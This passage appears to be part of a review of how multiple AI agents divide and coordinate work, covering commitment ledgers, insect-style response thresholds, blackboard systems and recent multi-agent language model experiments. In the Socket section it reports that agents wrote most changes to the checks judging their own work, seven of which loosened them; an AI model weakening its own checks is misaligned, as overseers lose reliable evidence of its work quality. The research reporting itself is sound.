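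Agent communication languages such as FIPA ACL tied the meaning of a message to the sender's state of mind. In FIPA ACL, an agent may inform another that a file conversion is finished only if it believes this and intends the other to believe it. If the files turn out to be unusable, the sender may have been lying or mistaken, or its program may contain nothing that anyone could identify as a belief. An outsider can't tell which, or whether the agent broke the standard. Singh (1999) made this objection, arguing that definitions based on beliefs and intentions don't suit independent agents of different designs, because nobody can determine those mental states in a uniform way. Wooldridge (1998), in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, defined a precise test for the problem, which is whether someone can decide from an agent's program alone if the agent meets the conditions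 for the messages it sends.

Singh proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create. Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, writes a commitment as

C(x, y, G, p),

where the debtor x owes it to the creditor y to bring about p, and G is the group whose rules apply and which settles disputes. If the converting agent is x and the search agent is y, then p might be that every old recipe opens in the new format. Anyone with access to the files can check this. A commitment then has a life cycle made up of six operations:

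| Operation | Who can perform it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Create | the debtor, for example by promising or taking on a role | the commitment begins |
| Discharge | the debtor, by bringing about p | the commitment ends in success |
| Cancel | the debtor, within the group's rules | the commitment ends without success |
| Release | the creditor or the group | the debtor no longer owes anything |
| Delegate | the new debtor or the group | another agent takes over the debt |
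| Assign | the creditor, if authorized, or the group | another agent becomes the creditor |

Singh considers the conditions for canceling a commitment as important as those for fulfilling it, because agents would be too rigid if they could never cancel and their commitments would be worthless if they always could. A group could require the converting agent to give notice and a reason for canceling, which would bring back the duty to inform as a public rule. If the agent gave up silently, the commitment would remain open in the record, and others could see that it was overdue without knowing what the agent believed.

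Supporters of the older approach can reasonably reply that Grosz and Kraus offer their theory as a specification for people who design agents, and designers can inspect their own programs. Tambe's pilots all ran the same rules, so outside verification mattered little. A public record also can't make an agent do the work or notice that the work has become impossible. That depends on something inside the agent, which theories of joint intention try to describe. Even before Singh's objection, Tambe had doubted that individual commitments without joint goals could fully account for teamwork.

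Philosophers disagree about a similar question, whether agreements are central to group activity. *The Dynamics of Intention in Collaborative Activity* describes accounts by Raimo Tuomela and Margaret Gilbert in which agreements, and the obligations they create, are central. Singh's case for public commitments is strong when agents come from different companies, because no participant can inspect the others. A team built by one developer needs public commitments less, as long as the developer can understand what goes on inside its agents.

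### Promises made by language models

Classic agents ran on explicitly programmed beliefs, goals and plans, but developers of language model agents often can't read these in the code. Bădică and colleagues describe a language model's knowledge as a black box. A developer can read the harness code, but it doesn't show how the model will act on a promise. By Wooldridge's test, definitions based on beliefs are even harder to apply to language model agents than to the agents of the 1990s.

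Bădică and colleagues also point out that telling a language model a new fact doesn't permanently revise what it knows. A fact in the prompt affects the current session, and a lasting change to the model requires further training. The same applies to promises. A model can write "I'll let you know if the conversion fails", but if that sentence later drops out of its context, the model has no reminder of the promise. In Cohen and Levesque's theory, an agent that lacks the commitment to inform its partners doesn't have a joint persistent goal. Language model agents can state that commitment without having it, and coding agents that agree in conversation on how to divide the work do sometimes break their promises to each other.

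The duty to inform is still a useful instruction for these agents, and ordinary code could enforce part of it. A harness could store open promises outside the model, re-insert them into its context at each step, and alert the search agent if the converting agent's run ended with a promise unfulfilled. It would be less able to catch an agent that had privately decided the task was impossible and moved on to something else. STEAM's rule about communication overhead is also relevant, because every message takes up tokens in the context of each agent that reads it.

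STEAM's designers had to specify for Tambe's pilots which facts would end each activity and how the members' parts depended on one another, whereas a language model may be able to work much of this out from a description of the task. But Bădică and colleagues warn that natural language is ambiguous, so two agents may agree that the recipes should be "converted" and mean different things by it. A condition that a program can test, such as every recipe opening without an error, leaves less room for misunderstanding.

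*The Civilization Framework* (Liu, 2026) builds directly on Singh's idea to propose a way for AI assistants that serve different people to work together. Each person has a permanent ledger, and agents can add entries to it but can't change earlier ones. Singh's "delegate" operation can move a debt from one agent to another, but in Liu's framework the person always remains responsible for what their agents promise, because an individual agent may exist only briefly.

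One signature is enough for routine information, such as a list of software versions. For a change in a commitment's status, such as a revised deadline or a claim that the work is finished, the other agent must countersign before either agent records the change as settled in its ledger. The receiving agent reads the facts and records its own judgment before opening the sender's conclusion. It can countersign only within limits set by its owner, and refers everything else to that person. Two matching ledgers are a practical substitute for mutual belief and leave an audit record.

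Liu mentions several other recent systems that record commitments between language model agents, including one that uses typed certificates and another that links commitments to a graph. The Agent Payments Protocol applies a similar idea to purchases, with three grades of commitment and a countersignature from the merchant.

There is little evidence yet that such records make language model agents more dependable. Liu uses a version of the ledger every day to coordinate dozens of one person's agents, but the paper's experiment tests a different part of the design. In 1,908 trials, one model answered questions after receiving information from upstream, some of it wrong. When the model had limited means of checking, it adopted 54.2% of wrong claims if they arrived first and 31.6% if it had already recorded its own answer. With full means of checking, it adopted only 4.2% of wrong claims that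 arrived first. Liu calls these results exploratory because a planned check on tool use failed and the prompts differed in length. The results give some support to recording a judgment before seeing the sender's conclusion, and stronger support to letting agents check claims themselves. An experiment on promises would have to compare how often agents keep their promises with a ledger and without one.

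Liu's ledger also serves as a task board. An incoming request becomes a task that any of the recipient's agents can claim, so the work can go ahead even if the agent that made the original promise no longer exists.

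## Coordinating through a shared workspace

On a task board like Liu's, an agent can pick up work without knowing who left it there. Agents can even divide work without making promises or sending messages to one another, as long as each can see the state of the work and react to it. If the recipe program comes with a list of failing tests, an agent can fix one failure and leave, and the next agent will find a shorter list.

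The French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé named this kind of coordination "stigmergy" in 1959, after studying how termites build. When one termite deposits earth, the deposit prompts another to add more. According to Heylighen's *Stigmergy*, agents need only act locally, leave visible traces and respond adequately to the traces of others. The last requirement is the hardest. If ten identical agents respond to the same failing test by trying to fix it, nine of them are duplicating work.

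### Response thresholds

An insect colony has the same difficulty, since it has no manager and many of its workers are much alike. One explanation of how workers divide the tasks gives each of them a threshold θ for each task. A task also has an urgency s, which grows while nobody does it, as when larvae get hungrier. A worker takes up the task with probability

P = s² / (s² + θ²).

When urgency equals a worker's threshold, the worker responds with probability one half. At an urgency of s = 4, a worker with a threshold of 2 responds with probability 16/20 = 0.8, and a worker with a threshold of 8 responds with probability 16/80 = 0.2. The first worker will do most of this task, though nobody assigned it. If both have a threshold of 4, each responds half the time and neither specializes.

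The arrangement still works well when workers are lost. If the worker with the low threshold dies, the undone task becomes more urgent, and at s = 16 the other worker responds with probability 0.8. Edward Wilson saw something similar in *Pheidole* ants in the 1980s. Large workers usually left the brood to small ones, but began tending it when Wilson removed most of the small workers.

All this assumes that thresholds differ to begin with. Theraulaz, Bonabeau and Deneubourg (1998), in *Response threshold reinforcement and division of labour in insect societies*, showed how differences can arise among identical workers. In their model, a worker's threshold for a task falls while it does the task and rises while it doesn't. Suppose agents A and B both start with thresholds of 4 for testing and for documentation, both tasks have an urgency of 4, and thresholds move by 1 each round. By luck, A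 starts with testing and B with documentation. If A keeps testing, its probabilities change like this:

| | Threshold for testing | Chance of taking it up | Threshold for documentation | Chance of taking it up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 0.50 | 4 | 0.50 |
| After 1 round | 3 | 0.64 | 5 | 0.39 |
| After 2 rounds | 2 | 0.80 | 6 | 0.31 |
| After 3 rounds | 1 | 0.94 | 7 | 0.25 |

B's figures are the reverse of A's, so a coin flip has led the two agents to specialize. If both had started with testing, documentation work would have piled up. At an urgency of 12, an agent with a threshold of 6 takes up documentation with probability 0.8, so one of them would probably have switched to it and kept doing it.

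Language model agents lack some of what the threshold model requires. The effects of practice last only as long as an agent's context, its notes and the tools it has built. An agent that restarts without them returns to its original thresholds. The threshold model also relies on chance to make workers differ, but copies of one language model often make identical choices.

### A blackboard with a scheduler

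Engineers arrived at shared workspaces by another route. In the 1970s, a group at Carnegie Mellon University built Hearsay-II, a program that understood spoken requests. Erman, Hayes-Roth, Lesser and Reddy described it in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (1980). Speech is ambiguous at every level. Sounds and words each help identify the other, so no fixed order of steps works well.

Hearsay-II split the job of interpreting speech among specialist programs. One divided the signal into segments, another proposed words that fitted the syllables, and another used grammar to predict which words might come next. The programs communicated only through a common store called the blackboard, where each wrote its hypotheses and rated their credibility. The blackboard had levels running from raw sound up to whole phrases. When a specialist could use a new hypothesis, the specialist's proposed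 action went onto a list. A scheduler estimated the value of every action on the list and ran the most promising one. This changed the blackboard, which usually triggered new proposals. With a vocabulary of about 1,000 words, the system interpreted 90% of test sentences correctly.

The specialists differed by design, so Hearsay-II had no symmetry to break. The scheduler prevented duplicated effort by deciding which specialist acted next, but it never split the task. Like an auction, it could choose badly if the estimates of each contribution's value were wrong. The specialists also had to share a notation to read one another's hypotheses. For the recipe program, that notation would be the storage format. A blackboard would have exposed the dependency between search and the shopping list, but only because its designer would have had to choose the format before the work began.

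### Agents that see only their surroundings

Without a scheduler, agents have to choose their own actions from what they can see. *Benchmarking LLMs' Swarm intelligence* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested thirteen language models under conditions close to an insect's. In its benchmark, SwarmBench, agents move around a grid. Each sees a five-by-five area of the grid, remembers the last five rounds, and can send nearby agents an anonymous message of about 120 characters.

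Two of the five tasks show how different the demands can be. In Pursuit, agents catch a faster prey when agents or walls fill all four squares next to it, so the hunters need to take different sides. In Transport, they have to do the same thing at the same moment. A heavy block has a mass of 5, and each agent adds a force of 2 and a mass of 1. A group of k agents can move the block only if

2k ≥ k + 5,

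which means at least five agents pushing the same way. With an irregularly shaped block, only o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 managed an average score above zero. More agents helped with a simpler block but made foraging worse, probably because the agents got in each other's way. Some groups jammed a passage. Others shared information within a cluster and left the rest of the swarm uninformed, or forgot where the nest was once it had dropped out of their five-round memory.

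Messages strongly influenced what an agent did next, but their content was only weakly related to the group's performance. Movement and joint pushing predicted success better. Ruan and colleagues infer that the agents coordinated mainly by watching each other and their surroundings. That may be right, but joint pushing is almost the task itself in Transport, so its correlation with the score isn't surprising.

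Those models are now old, and they had no training for the tasks. Zou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Waggle*, trained a single policy and gave it to every agent in a swarm. The agents have no roles and don't know how many others there are. They leave traces that record how much evidence supports a claim, how much conflicts with it, and how long the trace has left before it expires. Zou and colleagues tested this on three SwarmBench tasks and on SILO-BENCH, where each agent holds a private piece of information and can exchange evidence with only a few neighbors. They compared it with simpler ways of coordinating:

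| | SwarmBench score, 16 agents | SwarmBench score, 64 agents | SILO-BENCH success, 16 agents | SILO-BENCH success, 64 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 0.22 | 0.63 | 10.7% | 11.7% |
| Passing messages, no lasting traces | 0.35 | 0.17 | 74.7% | 14.3% |
| Expiring traces, hand-written rule | 0.39 | 0.62 | 77.6% | 15.0% |
| Expiring traces, trained rule | 0.54 | 1.04 | 86.3% | 58.2% |

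With 64 agents on the grid, agents that passed messages did far worse than agents that couldn't communicate. Traces under a hand-written rule didn't cause this drop in performance, but they hardly helped 64 agents on SILO-BENCH. The trained agents did best in every column. So a shared record may be of little use to a large group until its members learn how to respond to it.

When new evidence contradicted what a group had settled on, agents whose traces never expired usually still recovered, but they took longer to rebuild their answer than those whose traces expired. Agents that couldn't register the conflict or revise a commitment didn't recover.

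Zou and colleagues also prove that some groups of identical agents can never single out a leader unless something breaks the symmetry between them. Suppose six identical agents stand in a ring, each with the same view, and none of them acts at random. They all make the same move, so their views remain identical after every round. In leader-election tests, giving agents a temporary priority helped mainly on networks with this kind of symmetry.

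### Roles that form around artifacts

Agents have little to build in SwarmBench's grid worlds. Pal, Wang and Buehler's SwarmWorld (2026) put hundreds of initially identical agents in a simulated environment where they could gather materials, build things and write programs to control what they built. According to Envisioning's *SwarmWorld* (2026), a glossary entry on the study, the simulator then removed the agents and tested whether what they had built still worked under disturbances the agents had never seen. This is a better test than asking the agents or another language model whether the result is good.

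The agents had no assigned roles, but they differentiated into explorers, builders, caretakers and coordinators. They moved between these as their society's technology matured, much as the threshold model would predict when the urgency of tasks changes. The labels therefore describe what an agent was doing at the time, rather than a stable role that others could rely on it to fill. Most reuse of technology began when an agent came across an existing artifact, and less often through communication.

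The researchers compared these societies with the best result from many isolated searches. The societies built a broader and more resilient range of technologies, but isolated search remained competitive at producing the single strongest artifact. Differentiation may therefore add little when the goal is one good design.

In *TerraLingua* (2026), agents with scarce resources and limited lifespans could leave notes and signposts on a grid. Later agents used some of these markers to navigate and gather food. According to Cognizant's page on the study, a division of labor and cooperative norms emerged. An AI system called the "AI Anthropologist" produced the analysis, so the finding depends on how well that system recognizes a division of labor.

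Traces can also handle just one of the jobs involved in dividing work. In *MusicSwarm*, Buehler (2025) had identical models compose a long piece of music bar by bar, leaving each other signals about harmony and rhythm. The task was already split into bars, so the traces helped the parts fit together. In *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems* (2026), shared memory decays, so agents also have to maintain it by rereading, summarizing and rewriting old text. The drawback of letting traces expire is that useful ones disappear along with stale ones unless an agent spends tokens renewing them.

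### Claiming tasks through files

Software projects already have a shared workspace in their code repository. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an experiment from early 2026 in which 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler with no coordinator and no way to message each other. Each agent chose its own task, usually what looked like the next most obvious problem, and claimed it by writing a text file named after the task into a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system Git accepted the first claim and the second agent had to pick another task. When an agent finished, it merged its changes with everyone else's and deleted its claim. A new session then started with an empty context.

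The project ran for two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler that could compile version 6.9 of the Linux kernel for three types of processor and passed 99% of most compiler test suites. It still relied on GCC, an established compiler, for a few stages, and the code it generated was less efficient than what GCC produced with all of GCC's optimizations turned off.

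While hundreds of separate tests were failing, the agents could easily divide the work by each taking a different test. Once nearly all the tests passed, each agent tried to compile a different open-source program. The method stalled on the Linux kernel, which is a single huge task. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes, so sixteen agents made no more progress than one. In terms of the threshold model, one task had become so urgent that every agent responded to it. Claim files can't help much there, because an agent steered away from a taken task has no other task to go to.

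Carlini got the agents making progress again by changing the test results each one saw. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel then failed to run, the fault was in the new compiler's set. Different agents now got different failures and could work in parallel, though some bugs appeared only when two particular files were both in that set, and these took a further search to find. The quick version of the ordinary tests similarly ran a random sample that stayed the same for each agent but differed between agents. The agents still allocated tasks among themselves, but a person had to split up the work when that became difficult.

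Carlini did assign a few agents standing roles, such as writing documentation, improving the compiler's speed and merging duplicate code. Merging was necessary because language models often rewrite functions that already exist. A claim file can stop two agents from taking the same task, but not from writing the same function in two different tasks. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones until Carlini added stricter automatic checks on every change. Cursor had more trouble with locks like these claim files because its agents sometimes failed to release them.

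Carlini's experiment shows that a claim file and good tests can keep 16 agents doing useful work for days at a time. The claims stay in the repository's history, where anyone can look up which agent was working on what. But Carlini didn't test one agent working alone on the same budget, so we can't tell whether using a group was worth it.

### When agents write the to-do list

In Carlini's project the tests came mostly from outside. The security company Socket went further and let agents supply much of the work. *Instant Software Factories* (Jiang and Lysenko, 2026) describes about 30 agents that maintained one of Socket's products through GitHub, a site for hosting code and discussing changes to it. Each agent had a standing objective, such as finding bugs, and ran on a schedule. On each run it read the board, did one limited task and stopped. The agents had assigned roles, but no orchestrator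 directed them, and they coordinated through the traces they left on GitHub.

Before the agents started, developers merged about 2.2 changes a day. Afterwards the average was about 35. On a sampled day, each change cost roughly $17, excluding automated testing. Open issues rose to 323 as the agents found bugs, then fell to about 140 and stayed there, with as many new reports as fixes. Urgency in the threshold model likewise levels off once the workers keep pace with it.

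Unlike the ants, whose larvae get hungry whether or not the ants are looking for work, the agents in Socket's project created most of the work they then did, filing 95% of the 704 new issues. The number of merged changes could therefore overstate how much the product improved. The agents also wrote 40 of the 58 changes to the automatic checks that judged their own work. Two language models rated the agents' changes and found seven that loosened the checks. Jiang and Lysenko found no sign of deliberate gaming, and people had reviewed these changes.

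At least 25 of the 450 fixes were wrong. Of these, 22 were reported within a day of merging, mostly by the bug-hunting agents, so the board helped to catch mistakes as well as spread the work. Seven of the faulty fixes reached users uncorrected. The before-and-after comparison is weak evidence that the agents caused the jump in output, because their number and instructions kept changing during the 15 days, and no other arrangement did the same work for comparison.

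### Forty-five agents choosing where to look

None of these projects compared agents that chose their own parts of the work with agents that were assigned theirs. Anthropic came closer in August 2026, when it had agents search for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. It gave 45 agents the same prompt, a virtual machine each and a shared forum. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided which ones were valid and new. For comparison, Anthropic assigned other agents to particular sections of the projects' core code, with no contact between them. Both groups ran Claude Mythos Preview.

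| | 45 agents with a forum | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Where they searched | wherever they chose | assigned sections of core code |
| Vulnerabilities found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Found per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |

Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in tokens per find when only the core code is counted. The forum group looks three times as efficient overall, but about half of its finds lay outside the core code, where the independent agents were not instructed to look. Within the core code, the forum group still made about 5 finds per million tokens against 3.2, but one side had only 21 finds, too few to read much into the difference.

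Most of the visible advantage therefore came from the freedom to choose where to search. The agents searched where they expected flaws to be easiest to find, while the people who wrote the assignments had left out a good deal of the code worth searching. Including the omitted directories in the assignments might have closed much of the gap.

The forum group found only 12 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, despite using four times as many tokens. Agents that search wherever they find the most flaws have little reason to search unpromising parts of the code, so someone who needs every part searched may still want to assign parts to agents. Assignment did not guarantee thoroughness either, since the independent agents missed roughly 120 flaws in the core code that the forum group found.

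Anthropic also reports that agents in the forum group built their own tools and learned to specialize in particular types of flaw. This resembles falling thresholds more than anything in the compiler project did, where every session began with an empty context. An agent that kept its own machine could keep its tools, and each tool would make the next flaw of that type easier to find. Anthropic expects this kind of specialization to outperform uncoordinated search. It hasn't shown this yet, because it doesn't report how much the agents specialized, and the similar yield in the core code suggests that specializing didn't make them much more efficient there. The groups also differed in several ways. To isolate the effect of sharing, Anthropic would need a third group that could search anywhere but had no forum.

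The task was also a forgiving one. Even if all 45 agents had picked a project at random, they would have left only

15 × (14/15)^45 ≈ 0.7

projects without anyone on average. Two agents that search the same file waste some tokens but do no damage, and an agent that misses a flaw doesn't spoil anyone else's work. When Anthropic had groups of agents build a game together, where the parts did depend on each other, the results were much worse.

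## Whether copies of one model take different parts

In an early version of Anthropic's game-building experiment, 30 agents running the same model started at the same moment, and 18 of them gave their branches (separate lines of work in the shared code) the same name, "mvp-game-loop". When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each create something impressive, over half chose either a ray tracer (a program that computes images by following rays of light) or a compiler that can compile itself. These agents could talk to one another, but the ones with similar projects still ran into similar failures. In a writers' workshop with no guidance on subject matter, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

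Identical choices do more damage when agents share a limited resource. In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited bandwidth and had no other means of coordinating. They soon wrote background programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second, a tactic that might help one agent but helps none when they all use it. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117, or about one in 20,000.

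Agents this alike would cover even fewer tasks than the ten that picked at random.

### Where a difference could come from

According to Anthropic, agents differ only in their context, scaffolding and underlying model. Their contexts may contain different files, records of past work, or names, and an agent that starts later can see what earlier ones did. But if copies of one model start together with the same prompt, the only remaining difference is sampling randomness. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token and then draws one, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0, the model nearly always takes the most likely token.

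*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) measured how much variety this produces by giving 105 models 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", eight times each at a requested temperature of 1.0. Oak made up 95% of the trees named. When asked to pick any word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. Avoiding the most common answer added little variety, because most models then chose the same runner-up. For example, mustard made up 91% of the condiments that weren't ketchup. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of 20 categories. Parikh also examined three families of open models at successive stages of training. The largest shift toward the common answers came with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a model on example responses.

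Researchers disagree about how similar models' longer answers are. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that individual models repeat themselves across answers and that different models give similar answers, but *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) argues that the earlier paper did not compare its similarity scores with a demanding enough baseline. Parikh avoids this problem by counting exact matches between single words. But choosing a task is different from naming a tree, so experiments on splitting work are better evidence.

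Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, put two copies of a model in front of eight colored balls. The copies chose at the same time, without messages, and a ball counted as taken only if exactly one of them chose it. If both draw from the same probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_K over K balls, they collide with probability p₁² + p₂² + … + p_K². This sum is smallest when all the balls are equally likely, and then it equals 1/K. So the two copies choose different balls with probability at most 1 − 1/K. To clear eight balls in the minimum of four steps, they must succeed with eight, six, four and two balls left, and the chance of that is at most

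7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2 ≈ 0.27.

No prompt, model or temperature can beat this limit while both copies draw from the same distribution. Yuan and colleagues allowed ten steps, which leaves room for some collisions, and varied both the temperature and the labels that told the agents apart. The agents succeeded this often:

| | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical descriptions | 0.7% | 12.7% | 11.3% |
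| Labels "A0" and "A1" | 92.7% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Labels "Leader" and "Follower" | 100% | 99.3% | 99.3% |

The labels worked because the agents also had a procedure for using them. The prompt included instructions to work out whether each target needed one agent or both, put the targets in order, and take the share that matched their label. Agents given the labels without this procedure failed every time at temperature 0, because the labels alone didn't determine which balls each agent should take, so the "Leader" and "Follower" would still reach for the same one.

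### Ten agents and a hidden number

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) gave copies of a model a game that they can usually win only by behaving differently from one another. Ten agents each guess a number from 0 to 50, and the guesses must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate, see one another's guesses or learn how many others are playing. After each round, they learn only whether the sum was too high or too low.

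In Riedl's example, ten agents' guesses must add up to 55. If everyone guesses 5, the sum is 50, and if everyone guesses 6, it is 60. Agents that all react alike will alternate between the two forever. They could win if five guessed 5 and five guessed 6, but nobody tells them which agents should guess which number.

Riedl first ran 7,150 groups of three to fifteen agents at various temperatures. Each extra member lowered the odds of success by about 8%, and raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased them by about 50%. The main experiment used groups of ten copies of GPT-4.1 at temperature 1, with 200 groups in each of three conditions:

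- In the plain condition, agents received the rules and advice to use binary search, which means guessing the midpoint of the range that remains.
- In the persona condition, each agent also received a short biography, for example of a quantum computing engineer who likes classical music.
- In the third condition, agents had personas and an instruction to think about what the others might guess. The prompt suggested that others might be "guessing higher or lower" and told the agent to complement them.

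GPT-4.1's success rates in the game did not differ significantly between the three conditions, so neither the personas nor the instruction to think about others measurably helped.

What changed was how the agents' guesses related to one another. Riedl looked for synergy, which is information that several sources give only in combination. Suppose two people toss coins and a lamp lights if the coins match. Either coin alone reveals nothing about the lamp, but the two together settle the matter. For two agents i and j, Riedl split the information that their current guesses give about their next guesses into four parts:

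I(Xᵢ, Xⱼ; T) = Uᵢ + Uⱼ + R + S.

Here Xᵢ is agent i's current guess minus an equal share of the target, sorted into "high" or "low", and T is the pair's next state. I measures how much knowing the guesses reduces uncertainty about T. The U terms are information that only one agent provides, R is redundant information available from either, and S is the synergy. A second test asked whether the group's total error V predicts the next round's error better than the agents do when their separate contributions are added up:

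S_macro = I(V_now; V_next) − [I(X₁; V_next) + … + I(X₁₀; V_next)].

Short games can produce such patterns by chance, so Riedl compared each result with data shuffled in two ways. The first swapped guesses among the agents within each round, which preserves the group's sum but removes any stable identity, such as an agent that always guesses high. The second shuffled short blocks of rounds, which preserves identities within each block but disrupts how agents adapt to one another over time.

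The synergy results are mixed. On the pairwise test, 37% of plain groups and 44% of persona groups had significant synergy, compared with 18% of groups in the third condition, where agents thought about each other. A stricter version, which compared the groups with agents that search independently, found synergy only in the third condition. On the whole-group test, about 3.5% of groups were significant at the 5% level, no more than chance would produce, but a test that combined all the groups was highly significant.

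Other measures separated the conditions more clearly. Agents in the same group differed more consistently from one another when they had personas, and most consistently when they also had the instruction. The current guesses of three agents predicted the group's next error only in the third condition. Riedl interprets this as a change from a loose collection of agents to an integrated team with complementary roles. However, the roles came partly from the prompt, which had already suggested guessing high and guessing low. Riedl also found that success was associated with synergy and redundancy together, but not with either alone. The third prompt's estimated benefit through synergy was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053).

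Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, using 100 groups per condition. The table also gives the share of groups in which the agents differed significantly from one another:

| Model | Success: plain | Success: persona | Success: persona and instruction | Groups with differing agents: plain | Groups with differing agents: persona | Groups with differing agents: persona and instruction |
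|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% | 86% | 92% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% | 68% | 77% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% | 64% | 77% | 86% |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% | 89% | 94% | 97% |

The small Llama model's agents differed from one another in most groups but seldom won, which shows that differing isn't enough. Ten identical agents doing a strict binary search win only if the target is a multiple of ten, which would be about one game in ten if targets were evenly spread. The small Llama did hardly better. An agent that always guesses high helps only if others guess low by the right amount.

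Personas raised Gemini's success rate by 15 percentage points and Qwen3's by 20. With 100 groups per condition, gains this large are unlikely to be due to chance. Adding the instruction to think about others then lowered both success rates. Qwen3's agents had particular trouble with the instruction. They might note that 8 had been too low and 9 too high, overlook that the other agents had changed their guesses, and reason in circles. Riedl had to tell them to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering.

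### Predicting a copy of oneself

Reasoning about the other agents helps less when they are copies of the same model. If two copies are working on the recipe program and each expects the other to take search, both will take printing. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, agents predicted their partner's choice with over 90% accuracy when both had to choose the same ball, but with only about 30% accuracy when they had to choose different ones.

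In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told thirteen models that they were playing one-round games against copies of themselves. They scored each result against a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone. A score of 0 matched the equilibrium, 1 was the best joint result and −1 was the worst. Many models did well at games that reward matching. In the game that rewards choosing differently, several small open models scored below −0.5, worse than if they had randomized.

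GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in that game. Two indistinguishable agents could hardly do this, because of the limit that Yuan and colleagues proved. Sinishaw and colleagues say the agents had no player index to break the tie, but they also say they queried the two copies as Player 1 and Player 2. The stronger model may have used those positions as labels. The frontier models didn't play the team games because running them would have cost too much. In team games with three actions, most of the open models scored below the equilibrium.

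Agents have more information to work with when they can see a collision and try again. *LoopBench* (Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues, 2025) arranged agents in rings of 3, 5 or 11, where each chose one of two colors and tried to differ from its neighbors. If all start with the same color and all switch at once, they stay in step indefinitely. GPT-4.1 Nano did almost exactly that. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 escaped the pattern. According to its private notes, some agents decided after several failed rounds to wait a turn before switching. In a smaller trial, GPT-5.1 agents used their ID numbers instead, so the agent with the lowest number switched and the others kept their colors. A simple program that changed color with a fixed 30% probability got closer to the best coloring than o3 did, though o3 was steadier once it had found a good one.

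Newer models invent ways to break a tie if the task gives them a number or a history to use. However, the tests used very small problems and few repetitions. In 2026, 18 of 30 agents still chose the same branch name.

### Mixed company

If copies are too alike, a developer could mix models. El Kandoussi (2026), in *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*, put seven different language models in a group chat and gave them a fictional project, usually a food delivery app with a budget of €50,000. Each agent's prompt contained only its own neutral name and a list of the other agents. Two language models labeled all 13,786 messages from 208 runs for five kinds of behavior: brief filler, comments on the conversation, giving a task to a named agent, naming specific technologies, and agreeing with a named agent. El Kandoussi compared the agents' mixes of these behaviors with a measure that equals 1 when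 two agents have the same mix and 0 when they have no behaviors in common.

| Group | Prompt | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Different models | own name and list of others | 0.56 |
| Different models | real model names instead of neutral ones | 0.77 |
| Eight copies of Llama 3.3 70B | own name and list of others | 0.85 |
| Different models | empty | 0.89 |

Mixed groups were clearly more varied than groups of one model, but only if the prompt told the agents something about their situation. With an empty prompt, different models behaved as uniformly as copies of one model, while removing only the list of other agents made no difference. Using real model names also made the agents more alike, and all of them shifted toward technical talk.

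This study measured conversational behavior, not task performance. Two agents that propose the same plan can still have different profiles because one chats and the other names databases. El Kandoussi argues that the group causes the differentiation, because the behaviors almost vanished when each agent worked alone. But an agent working alone has nobody to agree with or give tasks to, so two of the five behaviors could hardly occur.

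The mixed groups also contained an eighth model, DeepSeek R1, which the provider had withdrawn, so every call to it posted an error notice in the chat. El Kandoussi calls the groups' reactions spontaneous compensation. Agents reacted 13 times, in six of the 21 baseline runs. Eight reactions only noted the absence. Agents took over the missing agent's work twice and redistributed it three times. This is some evidence that agents can fill a gap without a rule like those in STEAM, but they did not do so reliably.

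### Weighing the remedies

Agents on a shared task need to differ in some ways and agree in others. On the recipe program, for example, they should choose different features but the same storage format. Many methods for making agents less alike make them differ in both kinds of choice.

Yuan and colleagues showed two agents the same list in opposite orders. With the simplest prompting method, success at splitting up the balls rose from 41% to 95%, but when both agents had to choose the same ball at the same time, success fell from 97% to zero. Higher temperatures caused a milder version of this tradeoff. Random seeds, the starting values for a model's sampling, give each copy a different draw, but from the same distribution, which may put 95% of its weight on one option. Randomness is more useful when agents can detect that they made the same choice and retry.

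Using different models produces more varied answers than sampling one model repeatedly. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026), answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.857, compared with 0.750 for answers from different models. But in Parikh's census, models from more than twenty laboratories agreed on oak. When Yuan and colleagues replaced one of their two agents with a different model, success at splitting up the balls under the simplest method rose only from 41% to 53%. Mixing models is probably more useful for getting them to catch each other's mistakes than for allocating tasks.

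Personas are easy to add, and they substantially helped two of the five models Riedl tested. Which personas a group had and how diverse they were made no detectable difference. The personas seem to have worked as labels that distinguished the agents, much like "A0" and "A1", which take up less of the prompt than biographies.

Staggered starts let later agents see what earlier ones have claimed. The gap must be longer than an agent needs to read the task, choose a part and post its claim. If this takes a minute, the last of 30 agents must wait at least 29 minutes. Anthropic says its 30 agents all came online together but reports no comparison with a staggered start. It suggests a central forum where agents can agree on protocols, but warns that this depends on how willing the agents are to collaborate. The agents that built the many ray tracers could already communicate.

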